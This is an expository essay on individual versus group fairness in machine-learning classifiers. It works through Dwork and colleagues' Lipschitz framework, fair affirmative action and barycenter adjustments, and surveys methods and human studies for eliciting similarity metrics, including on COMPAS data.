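A regulator can calculate the Earthmover distance before any vendor has built a classifier. If it is 0.03, no vendor that complies under total variation can accept the two groups at rates more than three percentage points apart. This limit depends on each group's whole distribution of scores, not just its average. Suppose everyone in T scores 0.5, while half of S scores 0 and half scores 1. Both groups average 0.5, but the Earthmover distance is again 0.5. A credit card company that prefers customers with middling scores, because they pay interest without defaulting,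 could accept everyone who scores 0.5 and half of those who score 0 or 1. It would then meet the condition while accepting all of T and half of S.

Eva defends a group version of the Lipschitz condition that addresses this kind of case. It requires that the gap between two groups' average scores from an algorithm be no larger than the gap between their actual rates of the predicted trait, such as repayment. If both groups repay equally often, applying the same limit to chances of acceptance would forbid the card company's rule.

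### A hostile vendor with a compliant classifier

Dwork and colleagues use loan advertising to show what a vendor can do when the groups are far apart. S makes up 10% of the population. The metric roughly follows credit scores and divides people into a low cluster and a high cluster. People in the same cluster are very close to each other and very far from everyone in the other cluster. The low cluster contains 90% of S and an equal number of people from T, who make up only 10% of T. People in the high cluster see an ad for a loan on good terms, while those in the low cluster see one on worse terms.

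A vendor hostile to S can abuse this arrangement, even though it may seem fair to give the better offer to people who are better able to repay. The vendor can replace the low cluster's advertisement with an insulting message designed to drive customers away, and it then loses 90% of S and 10% of T. It still complies, because everyone in the low cluster sees the same message. If the distance is 0 within a cluster and 1 between clusters, the Earthmover distance between S and T is 0.8, which equals the difference between the two losses.

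Adding a parity requirement would stop this vendor, but it would also force the vendor to give everyone the same chance of the good offer, whatever their credit score. Let p be the chance that someone in the low cluster sees the good offer, and q the chance for someone in the high cluster. Parity requires 0.9p + 0.1q = 0.1p + 0.9q, which is true only if p = q.

### Fair affirmative action

To avoid this collapse, Dwork and colleagues keep the Lipschitz condition within S and within T, drop it between the two groups, and require parity. They call the result fair affirmative action. Preferential treatment treats members of S differently from members of T, so the condition has to be relaxed for some pairs across the groups. The distances between groups may also be less reliable than those within a group.

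The procedure has two steps. First, the data owner gives each member of S a random stand-in from T. The stand-ins must be distributed like T itself, and similar members of S must have similar chances of getting each stand-in. Within these requirements, the data owner minimizes the average distance between people and their stand-ins. In the second step, the data owner solves the linear program for T alone and treats each member of S like their stand-in. The program adds the vendor's losses on S to the losses on the stand-ins. Dwork and colleagues also allow a version that leaves out the losses on S, for instance because the vendor has done no market research on S.

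In the example with three scores, the Lipschitz condition within S rules out matching S's lower half with T's lower half and S's upper half with T's upper half. The two halves of S are only 0.5 apart, but this plan would give them entirely different stand-ins, a total variation distance of 1. A mixture can satisfy the condition. Members of S who score 0 get a stand-in at 0.5 with probability 0.75 and one at 1 with probability 0.25. For members who score 0.5, these probabilities are reversed. If the lender keeps accepting members of T with a probability equal to their score, the chances of acceptance change as follows.

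| Group and score | Chance equal to score | Two-step procedure |
|---|---|---|
| S, score 0 | 0 | 0.625 |
| S, score 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.875 |
| T, score 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| T, score 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Average of S | 0.25 | 0.75 |
| Average of T | 0.75 | 0.75 |

The rates are now equal, and the condition holds within each group. It fails between the groups for people who score 0.5, because a member of S with that score has a chance of 0.875 and a member of T has 0.5, although the distance between them is zero. A member of S who scores 0 also has a better chance than a member of T who scores 0.5. This reverses their order but satisfies the condition, since their chances differ by only 0.125 and the distance between them is 0.5. For each member of S, there is a largest amount by which the difference in treatment from a member of T exceeds the permitted difference. Dwork and colleagues proved that the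 average of this amount over S is at most the average distance to the stand-ins. In the example, this limit is 0.5, while the actual excess is 0.375 for half of S and zero for the other half.

Dwork and colleagues also say that the procedure protects against the self-fulfilling prophecy, because it keeps people close to their stand-ins. A program that imposed parity without the cross-group condition would let the vendor favour the wrong members of S. In the example, though, the protection fails, because every plan that moves nobody down the scale has the same average distance, 0.5. One such plan swaps the probabilities, so that S's weaker half is accepted with probability 0.875 and its stronger half with 0.625. Both plans are equally good by the procedure's measure. Minimising the average squared distance instead would select the plan in the table.

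A further difficulty is that protected groups can overlap. Dwork and colleagues thought their approach would extend to several separate groups, but they left open how to treat people who belong to more than one.

### Meeting in the middle

The 2012 procedure moves S onto T's distribution. Zehlike, Hacker and Wiedemann (2017), in *Matching Code and Law*, object to imposing a privileged group's distribution on everyone else. They move all groups to the barycenter, a distribution between them that has the lowest average squared distance from the originals. For a single score, this means averaging the scores of people who hold the same rank in their own groups. In the example, if S and T are equally large, the lower half of each group moves to 0.25 and the upper half to 0.75. A lender that accepts people with a probability equal to the new score takes 50% of each group, so the total number of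 loans doesn't change. The 2012 procedure raises the overall rate from 50% to 75% if T's treatment stays the same, which a lender with a fixed budget couldn't afford.

Zehlike and colleagues add a parameter, θ, that runs from 0 for the original scores to 1 for the barycenter. In the example, the gap between the groups' acceptance rates is 0.5 × (1 − θ). The gap between a member of S and a member of T who both score 0.5 is 0.5 × θ. The two gaps add up to 0.5, so reducing one increases the other by the same amount. A θ of about 0.78 brings S's acceptance rate to 80% of T's, a threshold that US regulators use to flag possible discrimination. The method guarantees that nobody overtakes a higher-scoring member of their own group. However, it works poorly for small groups, and it takes away some of a usually disadvantaged group's advantage if that group happens to do better than the barycenter.

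Partial parity can be measured in several ways. *Fair Regression under Approximate Demographic Parity* (2026) also compares people who hold the same rank within their groups, and limits the average gap across ranks, the root-mean-square gap or the largest gap. If two groups get identical predictions except in their top tenth, where one group trails by 0.5, the average gap is 0.05, the root-mean-square gap is 0.16 and the largest gap is 0.5. A limit on the average gap could therefore allow a large disadvantage for that group's highest-ranked members.

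### Changing the metric instead

Dwork and colleagues also suggest adjusting the metric until the Lipschitz condition implies parity. The data owner looks for a new metric that stays as close as possible to the old one but makes the Earthmover distance between S and T small. They reason that people with unequal access to resources may have potential that their scores don't yet show, so one of the strongest members of S should count as similar to one of the strongest members of T, rather than to someone in T with the same score. The adjustment mainly changes distances between the groups and leaves those within each group alone, apart from possible rescaling. Dwork and colleagues note that some college admissions offices already do something like this when they add points to the SAT scores of disadvantaged students.

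In the example, adding 0.5 to every score in S makes the two distributions identical. The lender can then accept each person with a probability equal to their adjusted score, so the acceptance probabilities are 0.5 and 1 in both groups. This achieves parity and satisfies the Lipschitz condition for every pair under the new metric. Under the old metric, however, it treats two people with the same original score of 0.5 differently, accepting the one in S with probability 1 and the one in the other group with probability 0.5. That is a larger violation than the two-step procedure produced. Whether the lender has broken the condition therefore depends on which metric is right.

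### Is the conflict real?

This dependence on the metric is central to Binns's *On the Apparent Conflict Between Individual and Group Fairness* (2019). Binns, a computer scientist at Oxford, argues that disagreements over the two kinds of fairness are really about why the groups differ. Many technical papers instead treat individual and group fairness as competing values and look for the best compromise.

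Suppose a college finds that applicants from one group score lower on the SAT because they face more adversity, and estimates the average effect at 100 points. It can apply individual fairness with an adjusted metric, treating a 1500 from that group as similar to a 1600 from the other. If it thinks adversity explains the whole difference between the groups, it can also require statistical parity, which means equal admission rates. Both measures are based on the same belief about the cause of the difference. If the college instead thinks the difference results from personal choices, it can use raw scores in its metric. The matching group measure is then equal calibration, which requires a predicted chance of graduating to be equally accurate for both groups and permits unequal admission rates.

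Binns gives a similar example of a bank whose records show that women repay less often than men. Part of the difference may arise because clerks gave men more leeway on deadlines, or because more women are single parents with unpredictable expenses. If the bank considers these causes unjust, it can correct women's records in the metric or correct for the disparity at group level. Some men may complain in both cases that they lost a loan to a less qualified woman, so individual fairness doesn't avoid that complaint once the metric accounts for injustice.

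The familiar conflict arises when someone compares individuals by raw scores but requires statistical parity between groups, because the two measures rest on opposite beliefs. Binns points out that the individual measure can instead be the one that corrects for injustice, as when an adjusted metric conflicts with equal calibration. Binns also doubts that individual fairness treats people as individuals in any deep sense, because everyone with the same features still gets the same prediction. It still generalises about people, but in smaller groups.

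This is convincing as an argument about principles, but it helps less when the truth lies between the two beliefs. Suppose a lender thinks adversity explains half of S's shortfall of 0.5. It adds 0.25 to S's scores, which reduces the Earthmover distance to 0.25. The adjusted metric still permits a gap that parity forbids, so a lender that must achieve parity still faces a trade-off. By giving every member of S the same bonus, the lender also assumes that each has suffered the group's average disadvantage. Binns acknowledges that agreeing on such assumptions is hard, both empirically and politically.

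### Recent work on the trade-off

Xu and Strohmer (2024), in *On the (In)Compatibility between Group Fairness and Individual Fairness*, proved that the conflict is unavoidable under certain assumptions. They correct a model's predictions to achieve parity with the smallest squared error. Unless the original predictions already satisfied parity, the corrected ones violate the Lipschitz condition, even if it allows differences of up to K times the distance, for any fixed K. The best partial corrections also violate it. The correction moves the groups in different directions, so two people from different groups with the same original prediction get different results. The distance between them is zero, so the condition allows no difference in their results, whatever the value of K. Xu and Strohmer exclude constant predictions and pure lotteries, which satisfy both requirements but are useless.

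A looser form of individual fairness requires only that people within a distance ε of each other get results less than δ apart, so identical people may be treated slightly differently. In the example with the dial, if ε is 0.1 and δ is 0.2, the condition allows any θ below 0.4, which leaves a gap of more than 0.3 between the groups' acceptance rates.

The proof assumes that two people with the same prediction are at distance zero, even if they belong to different groups. In Binns's terms, this is the raw metric. Someone who thinks the same score shows more ability in a member of S than in a member of T would reject this assumption, and the impossibility result would not apply to the metric they prefer.

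In practice, how much pursuing parity reduces individual fairness seems to depend on how far apart the groups are, as the Earthmover theorem would suggest. *Alternative Fairness and Accuracy Optimization in Criminal Justice* (2025) describes a test by Zhou on Adult, a standard dataset for predicting income. Zhou used a method that pushes the groups towards parity, and found that it reduced individual fairness more when the groups' attributes were further apart. For a given distance, the loss was more likely when the groups had different averages than when one was only more spread out.

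Benítez-Peña, Kolic and colleagues (2026), in *Trade-offs Between Individual and Group Fairness in Machine Learning*, review methods that pursue both kinds of fairness. Most of these methods add a penalty for each kind of unfairness to the training objective and let the user set the weights. They found little guidance on how to choose these weights. The evidence is narrow because most tests use the same three datasets. Only 56% of the methods come with public code.

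The Earthmover theorem implies that the Lipschitz condition hardly limits the gap between groups that are well separated in the feature space, because the Earthmover distance between them is large. Benítez-Peña and colleagues suggest the opposite, that Lipschitz-like constraints can reduce disparities between such groups. *On the use of graph models to achieve individual and group fairness* describes the same problem for a method that links similar people in a network and evens out their predictions. If two communities have no links between them, the method can't bring their predictions together. The remedy is to add an artificial member to represent each group and link these representatives, which amounts to imposing group fairness separately.

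*Individual Fairness In Strategic Classification* (2026) studies people who change their features to get a better decision. It notes that strict parity can leave its optimisation problem without a solution, so it allows some deviation from parity. In the 2012 framework, a constant classifier always satisfies both parity and the Lipschitz condition, so this kind of impossibility must come from the designer's other requirements.

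*A Comprehensive View of Fairness through Distributional Stability* (Taturyan, Laclau and Clémençon, 2026) describes individual fairness and parity as two forms of stability. A classifier is individually fair if a small change in someone's features changes their prediction only slightly. It satisfies parity if its overall acceptance rate stays the same when the groups' shares of the population change. For example, if it accepts 80% of one group and 40% of another, the overall rate falls from 80% to 40% as the second group's share grows from 0% to 100%, and this drop equals the parity gap. The two requirements can still conflict. The two-step procedure in the table accepts 75% of applicants whatever the mix of S and T, but of two people who both score 0.5, it accepts one with probability 0.875 and the other with probability 0.5.

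## Where can the similarity metric come from?

In the previous examples, a lender could break the Lipschitz condition under one metric and meet it under another, so the result depends on who writes the metric and how. Dwork and colleagues expect a regulator or a civil rights organisation to supply it. Ideally, the metric would reflect how similar people truly are, but where nobody knows this, they would accept the best approximation "as agreed upon by society", open to continual revision. Their mathematics works with any metric, correct or not, so whoever chooses the metric decides much of the moral question before a vendor builds anything.

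### Metrics that institutions already use

Dwork and colleagues point out that many institutions already compare people in this way. Lenders use credit scores, and colleges combine test scores with grades. Advertisers assume that buyers of one product in one ZIP code resemble buyers of another product in another ZIP code. Publishing these metrics would already be a change. A credit score is a slightly awkward example because, as a single number, it looks more like a measure of quality than of similarity. That interpretation is less clear when a metric compares people on several attributes.

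Dwork and colleagues' most elaborate candidate is AALIM, an IBM cardiology project. It uses heart sounds, echo videos, electrocardiograms and physicians' reports to find past patients who resemble a new one, so that a physician can see what others concluded. They hoped that someone could extract a metric from AALIM and use it to check that similar patients get similar health insurance, but they acknowledged that it did not yet provide the distances they needed. The philosopher Will Fleisher, in *What's Fair about Individual Fairness?*, doubts that it contains the necessary moral judgements either. Medical similarity between patients doesn't determine which differences an insurer may charge for.

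Dwork and colleagues expected machine learning to help compare two people from the same group, but thought that comparing people from different groups might take human insight and knowledge of the field. They suggested building a metric for the majority, T, first, then giving each member of the minority, S, the position of some member of T. The minority's maths student in their example would take the position of the majority's finance student, and the distances to everyone else would follow. With 100 people in S and 900 in T, this takes 100 placements instead of 90,000 separate comparisons between the groups.

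They also asked how many distances a panel of experts would have to supply before a computer could estimate all the others to within a fixed factor. The problem gets easier if some of the estimates may be arbitrarily wrong, but that is a large concession because the fairness condition is supposed to protect every pair of people.

### Asking an arbiter

Finding a similarity metric is still an open problem. Du, Dwork and colleagues (2026) write in *Equitable Evaluation via Elicitation* that it "can be problematic", though they cite several positive results. One is Ilvento's *Metric Learning for Individual Fairness* (2019), which starts with a person called the fairness arbiter. The arbiter knows the field, has no explicit biases and answers honestly, but need not be able to explain what makes two people similar.

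The arbiter answers triplet questions, such as whether Ann is more similar to Ben or to Cara, and numerical questions about the distance between two people. Ilvento assumes that numerical questions are much harder to answer consistently, so the method uses as few of them as possible.

It helps that a metric can err safely in one direction. If an estimate is lower than the true distance, the classifier has to treat the two people more alike than necessary, and it still meets the true condition. Ilvento therefore looks for a submetric, which never overstates a distance by more than a small tolerance. One can be made by choosing a representative r and comparing everybody's distance from r:

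estimated distance between x and y = |d(r, x) − d(r, y)|.

By the triangle inequality, this can't exceed the true distance. To find the distances from r, a computer first uses triplet questions to sort everyone from nearest to farthest. It then gets the numerical distances of the first and last person in the list. If these differ by more than the tolerance, it splits the list in half and repeats the process on each half. Otherwise, it gives everyone in that part of the list the same distance. For 1,000 people and a tolerance of 0.05, sorting takes about 9,000 triplet questions, and splitting takes at most about 250 numerical answers, compared with 499,500 if every pair were measured.

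Estimating distances through a representative can lose detail. In the earlier loan example, Ben is 0.1 from Ann and 0.3 from Cara, so with Ben as the representative, the estimated distance between Ann and Cara is 0.2 instead of 0.4. The lender's best rule must then lower Ann's chance of a loan from 0.4 to 0.2, and its loss rises from 1.3 to 1.5. With Ann as the representative, all three estimated distances are exact.

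Ilvento remedies this by using several representatives and keeping the largest estimate for each pair. If at least one of two people is within γ of a representative, the estimate falls short by at most 2γ. Choosing representatives at random works well where people are densely packed under the metric, but it can leave small groups without one. A group that makes up 2% of the population has a 36% chance of supplying none of 50 random representatives. If that happens and its members are far from everyone else, the submetric may hardly distinguish them from one another.

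To cover people the arbiter has never seen, Ilvento assumes that a computer can learn from examples whether someone is within a given distance of a representative. Combining these predictions for many distances gives a rounded estimate of the actual distance. The method doesn't require the metric to have a particular mathematical form, but it relies on strong assumptions about the arbiter. In the main version, the arbiter's answers must be exact, consistent and stable over time, and if there are several arbiters, they must all agree. A relaxed version allows limited errors in the numbers and lets the arbiter call a comparison too close to decide.

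### Learning how much each feature counts

Most other methods assume a Mahalanobis distance. If x and y are two people's lists of features, then

d(x, y)² = (x − y)ᵀ K (x − y),

where K is a matrix of weights that a computer has to learn. This is ordinary straight-line distance after stretching, shrinking and mixing the features. It can express the adjustment from the previous section that added 0.5 to every score in S, if group membership is one of the features.

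A Mahalanobis distance can't always express the kind of cultural knowledge that motivated the 2012 framework. In the student example, suppose the only features are subject and group. The minority's maths student should be at distance zero from the majority's finance student, and the minority's finance student from the majority's maths student. The only Mahalanobis distance that satisfies both requirements puts all four students at distance zero from one another, including the strong and weak students of the same group. An engineer can solve this by adding a feature for the combination of subject and group, but first has to suspect that the combination matters.

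*Two Simple Ways to Learn Individual Fairness Metrics from Data* (2020), by Mukherjee and colleagues, presents two methods for learning a similarity metric's weights from examples of who is similar. The first uses groups of people whom somebody has judged comparable. Differences within such a group should not matter for the task, so the method discounts the directions in which the group's members vary. The second uses pairs marked as similar or dissimilar, and chooses weights that put similar pairs close together and dissimilar pairs far apart. Training with the learned metrics improved fairness on three tasks prone to gender or racial bias. Both methods depend on well-chosen examples. If no comparable group includes both men and women, for instance, the first method has no direct evidence that sex should be discounted.

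A regulator may find it easier to object to a decision than to pick examples in advance. In *Online Learning with an Unknown Fairness Metric*, Gillen, Jung and colleagues (2018) consider a regulator who "knows unfairness when he sees it". In each round, their algorithm assigns each available candidate a probability of being selected. The regulator then points out pairs of candidates that the algorithm treated too differently, but doesn't have to say by how much. The algorithm gradually learns which differences the hidden metric allows.

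Over T rounds, the number of violations grows with the logarithm of T, and the total shortfall in reward compared with the best fair policy grows with √T. Going from a thousand rounds to a million roughly doubles the bound on violations and multiplies the bound on the shortfall by about 32, so both become small per round. The guarantee holds even if an adversary chooses the candidates. But the algorithm learns by making unfair decisions, and the early ones affect real applicants.

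It also requires the regulator's objections to fit a Mahalanobis distance. *Metric-Free Individual Fairness in Online Learning* (2020), by Bechavod, Jung and Wu, drops this assumption because people's sense of similarity may not fit any metric. Someone might find Ann similar to Ben and Ben similar to Cara, but Ann and Cara very different, which can break the triangle inequality. An auditor still identifies violations, but they don't have to be based on a metric. This is more realistic about people, but it gives up the metric that Dwork and colleagues wanted everyone to be able to inspect.

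### Experts who make mistakes

Olson, Deng and colleagues (2026), in *Operationalizing Individual Fairness via Gradient Descent and Bradley-Terry Models*, return to triplet questions but allow for wrong answers. They use the Bradley–Terry model, a standard way to describe uncertain comparisons. The probability that an expert calls i more similar to j than to k is

1 / (1 + exp(d(i, j)² − d(i, k)²)).

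If the squared distances are 1 and 2, the expert picks the closer person 73% of the time. If they are 1 and 4, this rises to 95%.

The natural way to learn K is to find the weights that make the experts' answers most probable. Gradient descent does this by improving a guess in small steps, but it may not reach the right answer from a bad starting point. Olson and colleagues therefore start by treating every pair of people as a contestant in a tournament, where the winner is the pair that the expert judges to be further apart. The results give rough distances for all pairs, and an eigenvector calculation turns these into a first estimate of K. They proved that gradient descent from this starting point converges quickly, and that the remaining error shrinks in proportion to 1/n as the number of people n grows. In their experiments, a classifier that was fair under the estimated metric was about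 as fair under the true one.

The theorem assumes that the experts answer a fixed share of all possible triplets, which is a heavy demand. Answering 1% of the triplets means about 9,700 questions for 100 people and about ten million for 1,000 people.

The scale of the learned metric is a problem too. Under the model, Ben's distances of 0.1 to Ann and 0.3 to Cara imply that an expert would pick Ann as the more similar only 52% of the time. If experts pick Ann 95% of the time, the method infers much larger distances. More consistent answers therefore lead to a looser Lipschitz condition. But experts' certainty that Ann is closer doesn't establish how differently a lender may treat Ben and Cara, so somebody still has to set the scale.

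### Spreading a few judgements across a network

*FairExpand* (Salganik, Salha-Galvan and colleagues, 2025) deals with networks, such as the users of a recommendation service, in which somebody has supplied similarities for only a few pairs. The method first trains a model on its ordinary task, with a penalty for giving different representations to pairs known to be similar. It then uses these representations to predict which other pairs are similar, adds the most likely ones to the list and repeats both steps. Because the known pairs may cover only a small part of the network, it also adds some pairs at random.

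On six real networks, this method made the treatment of similar people more consistent and kept accuracy high. Salganik and colleagues make no assumption about where the first similarities come from, so any error in them can spread too. The random pairs are guesses, and some will link people who aren't alike. The method is useful when there are few expert judgements, but it doesn't guarantee any particular pair of people a limit on how differently they are treated.

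### What happened when people supplied the judgements

Two studies tested human judgement on records from COMPAS, the risk score that ProPublica had investigated. Wang, Grgić-Hlača and colleagues (2019), in *An Empirical Study on Learning Fairness Metrics for COMPAS Data*, recruited 29 Americans who reported having served on a jury, and kept the 20 who passed the attention checks and didn't rush. For the same 200 defendants, each participant estimated on a five-point scale how likely the defendant was to reoffend within two years, and decided whether to grant bail. Their accuracy averaged 62.4%.

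The researchers don't report how often the judges gave a defendant the same rating, but the bail decisions show how much the judges differed. The table gives the share of defendants the judges granted bail, sorted by each judge's own estimate of the risk.

| Judge's estimate of reoffending | Average | Strictest judge | Most lenient judge |
|---|---|---|---|
| Extremely unlikely | 99.6% | 96.8% | 100% |
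| Unlikely | 96.6% | 77.9% | 100% |
| Neither | 84.7% | 50.0% | 100% |
| Likely | 43.1% | 0% | 95.6% |
| Extremely likely | 18.9% | 0% | 76.5% |

Wang and colleagues then learned Mahalanobis distances from the risk ratings with three existing methods, using 140 defendants for training and 60 for testing. They compared the learned metrics with two baselines, straight-line distance and a standard correction for correlated features. The learned metrics were only slightly better than either baseline at predicting a defendant's rating from the five nearest defendants, but clearly better at predicting which of two defendants had a rating closer to a third's.

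A further test used COMPAS's own scores instead of the human ratings. Plain distance got 31% to 40% of such comparisons wrong, depending on how large a difference in scores the test required, and the best learned metric got 29% to 38% wrong. The improvement of two to five percentage points is about the size of the uncertainty that Wang and colleagues report, though they call it a large margin.

The more basic weakness is that the study never asked the judges which defendants were similar. It counted two defendants as similar if a judge gave them similar risk ratings, and the judges earned a bonus for each bail decision that matched whether the defendant later reoffended. The learned metric therefore reflects which defendants look equally risky to people paid to predict reoffending, and this may differ from which defendants deserve equal treatment.

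The survey also shows how much work it would take to build a metric. The judges took 71 minutes on average to answer 600 questions, or about seven seconds per question. At that pace, answering the 9,000 triplet questions for one of Ilvento's representatives would take about 18 hours.

Jung, Kearns and colleagues (2019), in *An Algorithmic Framework for Fairness Elicitation*, asked 43 undergraduates about fairness directly. They showed each student 50 random pairs of defendants, without revealing who had reoffended, and asked whether the two in each pair should receive equal treatment. The students were free to ignore criminal records, or to discount those of minorities if they thought the police watched minorities more closely. They called for equal treatment of 1,432 pairs, about 33 each. Jung and colleagues then trained the most accurate classifier that kept its predictions for each of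 these pairs close together, without turning the students' answers into a metric.

Enforcing the students' ideas of fairness reduced accuracy by very different amounts. Without constraints, the best classifier was wrong 32% of the time. Some students' constraints could be nearly satisfied with little extra error, while others pushed the classifier towards random guessing. The number of constraints explained only part of this variation. Among students who set about 16, error varied by nearly eight percentage points. Combining all 43 students' constraints gave the worst possible trade-off, but most of the conflict with accuracy came from roughly a quarter of the constraints.

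This doesn't show how often the students would agree about the same pair. The data contained about 17 million possible pairs, so if each student got a separate random selection, hardly any two students saw the same pair. Jung and colleagues also warn against drawing conclusions about COMPAS from the views of undergraduates, who aren't the people affected by it.

### Is similarity something one can measure?

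The studies leave it unclear whether the judges disagreed about the facts or about what similarity means. Jacobs and Wallach (2021), in *Measurement and Fairness*, think the second kind of disagreement is unavoidable. In the social sciences, a construct is something, such as socioeconomic status, that researchers can't observe directly and must infer from other data. Jacobs and Wallach call similarity between people an "essentially contested" construct, meaning it has several legitimate but sometimes conflicting interpretations. Any practical measure will therefore probably lack content validity, meaning it won't capture everything relevant about the construct. They criticise the phrase "as agreed upon by society" for hiding how hard it is to state and test the assumptions behind a metric.

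In one of their examples, some American health care programmes that offer extra help to patients with complex illnesses select patients by predicted cost, assuming that sicker patients cost more. But Black patients often had less access to care, so they cost less than equally ill white patients. In one such system, only 18% of the selected patients were Black. A similarity metric based on cost would place a sicker Black patient at distance zero from a healthier white patient with the same predicted cost, and the Lipschitz condition would then require that both have the same chance of extra help.

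The information about each person can also be incomplete. Du and colleagues cite a LinkedIn report finding that American women list 11% fewer skills than men in similar jobs with similar experience. Even a judge with a good idea of similarity will place these women too far from equally skilled men if the judge compares only their profiles. Du and colleagues therefore built a system that asks job-seekers follow-up questions before it estimates their skills.

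Jacobs and Wallach recommend saying openly which interpretation a measure is meant to capture, and then testing the measure. Ilvento assumes that a judge's answers are stable, but a regulator could check this by asking the same question a month later. It could also check whether the distances follow race more closely than the chosen interpretation can explain, and what happens to people when an institution uses the metric.

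This is a workable reply for many tasks, and it fits Dwork and colleagues' demand for a public metric that people can revise. But it doesn't justify the assumption that all qualified arbiters agree. Two people who know everything about a defendant may still disagree about whether a difficult childhood makes that defendant similar to someone with a shorter criminal record. More data won't settle that disagreement, so someone with authority has to choose. Jacobs and Wallach consider fairness itself just as contested, so turning to group measures doesn't avoid the choice.

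### Biases that judges share

Even when judges agree, they may all be wrong in the same direction. Fleisher accepts that combining many judgements removes random errors, but argues that it doesn't remove shared bias. Psychologists have found many biases that people don't notice in themselves, including racial and gender biases. Ilvento's arbiter has no explicit biases but could still have these.

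Suppose the true distance between two applicants from different groups is 0.1, but every judge overstates distances between the groups by 0.2 and also makes random errors of about 0.1. Averaging the answers of 20 judges reduces the random error to about 0.02, and averaging 2,000 reduces it to about 0.002, but the average stays close to 0.3 either way. Under total variation, a lender may then accept one applicant with a probability of 70% and the other with a probability of 40%, although the true metric would require at least 60% for the second applicant. The convergence theorem of Olson and colleagues doesn't help, because it recovers the metric behind the experts' answers. The bias also distorts the comparisons for which the framework most needs human judgement, since Dwork and colleagues wanted people to supply the comparisons between groups.

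A varied panel helps when only some of its members are biased. *Enhancing the Accuracy and Fairness of Human Decision Making* (2018) studied a different problem, how to assign cases to judges, using COMPAS data. Its algorithm kept decisions fair even when half of the judges were biased against a group, and it did better with a more diverse pool. This works because the algorithm can choose less biased judges, which would be impossible if everyone had the same bias.

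Fleisher proposes using a learned metric alongside measures that compare groups, which can expose a bias that can't be seen in any single pair of people. Philosophers similarly test their intuitions about cases against general principles. Group measures can also be biased, and a gap between groups doesn't prove that the metric is wrong, because the groups may differ in what matters for the task. But an unexplained gap gives a regulator a reason to re-examine how the metric compares people from different groups.

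This problem affects the procedure for fair affirmative action less than the basic framework. If judges overstate every distance between S and T by the same amount, every way of assigning stand-ins looks worse by that amount, so the best assignment doesn't change. As long as the distances within each group are right, the result is the same as with unbiased judges. This no longer holds if the bias varies from person to person, for example if judges are slowest to recognise talent in the strongest members of S.

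## Can the guarantee survive training on a sample?

If a regulator has settled on a metric, the linear program of Dwork and colleagues gives everyone in V fair chances of each outcome. The result is a list of those people and their probabilities, so it doesn't cover anyone who applies later.

If the metric covers newcomers, the data owner can extend the list to include them. In *Fairness Under Composition*, Dwork and Ilvento (2018) proved that, for decisions with two outcomes, total variation and a metric that obeys the triangle inequality, some probability always satisfies a newcomer's constraints without changing anyone else's probability. Their procedure starts from the probability of the nearest person on the list and moves it just far enough to remove each violation. Suppose a lender has already given Ann a 0.4 chance of a loan and Cara a zero chance. Ben is nearest to Ann, so he starts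 at 0.4. His distance from Cara is 0.3, so their chances can differ by at most 0.3, and the procedure lowers his to 0.3.

The procedure needs the newcomer's distance to everyone on the list, and it makes early decisions binding. In this example, 0.3 is the only value that satisfies both constraints, however good a borrower Ben turns out to be.

Most companies instead train a model. They use a sample of past cases to choose a formula that turns a person's features into a probability, then apply it to new people. Rothblum and Yona (2018) explain in *Probably Approximately Metric-Fair Learning* that fairness within the sample doesn't guarantee fairness to new people. If nobody in the sample belongs to some small group, a model can discriminate against that group and still satisfy the Lipschitz condition for every pair in the sample. A random sample of 5,000 people has a 61% chance of missing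 a group that makes up one person in 10,000. Checking the whole population isn't realistic, because a million people form about 500 billion pairs and future applicants aren't available yet.

### Allowing a small share of unfair pairs

Rothblum and Yona proposed a weaker requirement, approximate metric-fairness. Let h(x) be the probability that the model accepts x. For two people x and x′ drawn at random from the population, the model must satisfy

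Pr[ |h(x) − h(x′)| > d(x, x′) + γ ] ≤ α.

Here γ is a small extra difference that every pair may have, and α is the share of pairs that may exceed even that.

Rothblum and Yona proved that if a model meets this requirement on a large enough random sample, it almost certainly meets it in the population too, with slightly larger values of α and γ. The sample size needed depends on how flexible the type of model is and on how much α and γ are allowed to increase. Halving the allowed increase in either one quadruples the number of people needed.

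Rothblum and Yona divide the sample into pairs so that each person appears only once, which keeps the checks independent. A sample of 10,000 people gives 5,000 pairs. If a model chosen beforehand passes all 5,000 checks, one can be 95% confident that fewer than 0.06% of pairs in the population fail. A company that used the same people to choose the model can be less confident, because it may have picked a model that passes only on those people.

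A group that makes up 0.5% of the population takes part in only about 1% of random pairs. Even when α is only 1%, a model could therefore treat the group's members unfairly in every comparison and stay within the limit. Rothblum and Yona acknowledge that their guarantee doesn't protect individuals or small groups, only groups considerably larger than α, and those only on average.

The requirement can also be too weak when few people resemble one another. Suppose the population has 100 clusters of equal size, with distance 0 within a cluster and 1 between clusters. Only 1% of random pairs come from the same cluster, so with α at 1% the requirement rules out nothing. The choice of α therefore has to account for how many pairs are similar.

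Rothblum and Yona gave up perfect fairness for a computational reason. They constructed a problem in which a simple rule predicts everyone's label correctly, and gave it two possible metrics. Under the first, all people are at distance 1 from each other, so the rule is fair. Under the second, each person has a hidden counterpart at distance zero with the opposite label. A fair model must treat both people alike, so it is wrong half the time. Under a standard assumption in cryptography, no fast algorithm can tell which metric it has been given, even with a full description of that metric. A fast algorithm that must always be fair can therefore do little better than guess under either metric.

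These metrics are contrived, and perfect fairness may be feasible for more natural ones. Approximate metric-fairness avoids the difficulty because a random pair almost never consists of a person and their counterpart. Under the second metric, an approximately fair model may therefore give every person the opposite answer to someone who is identical for the task.

Rothblum and Yona found fast algorithms for linear and logistic models. The algorithms limit the average amount by which differences in treatment exceed the distances, because this is easier to optimise than the number of violations. With α and γ both at 0.05, the limit on the average is 0.05 × 0.05, or 0.0025. This limit ensures that at most 5% of pairs exceed their distance by more than 0.05, but it excludes many accurate models that would meet the requirement. The algorithms are guaranteed to match the accuracy only of models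 much fairer than required, such as those that violate the original condition for at most 0.25% of pairs. For logistic models, the computing time grows exponentially with how steeply the chance of acceptance may rise around a cutoff.

### Protecting many sets of comparisons

In *Fairness Through Computationally-Bounded Awareness*, Kim, Reingold and Rothblum deal with a learner that doesn't know the metric and can ask about only a limited number of pairs. Their requirement, metric multifairness, applies to comparison sets. Each of these is a set of pairs, such as all pairs of a woman under 30 and a man under 30. For every set S in a chosen collection C, the model f must satisfy

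average over S of |f(x) − f(x′)| ≤ average over S of d(x, x′) + τ,

where τ is a small constant. If every pair forms a set of its own, this is the pairwise condition with a little slack.

The protection depends on which sets the collection contains. Suppose group P has better credit than group Q on average, and the collection contains only the set of all pairs with one member from each group. The average distance in this set is large, so a lender can favour unqualified members of P over qualified members of Q. A richer collection would also contain the set of pairs in which both people are qualified, and the small average distance in that set would limit how differently the lender can treat them. Kim and colleagues suggest including every set that a computation of limited complexity, such as a short decision tree, can pick out.

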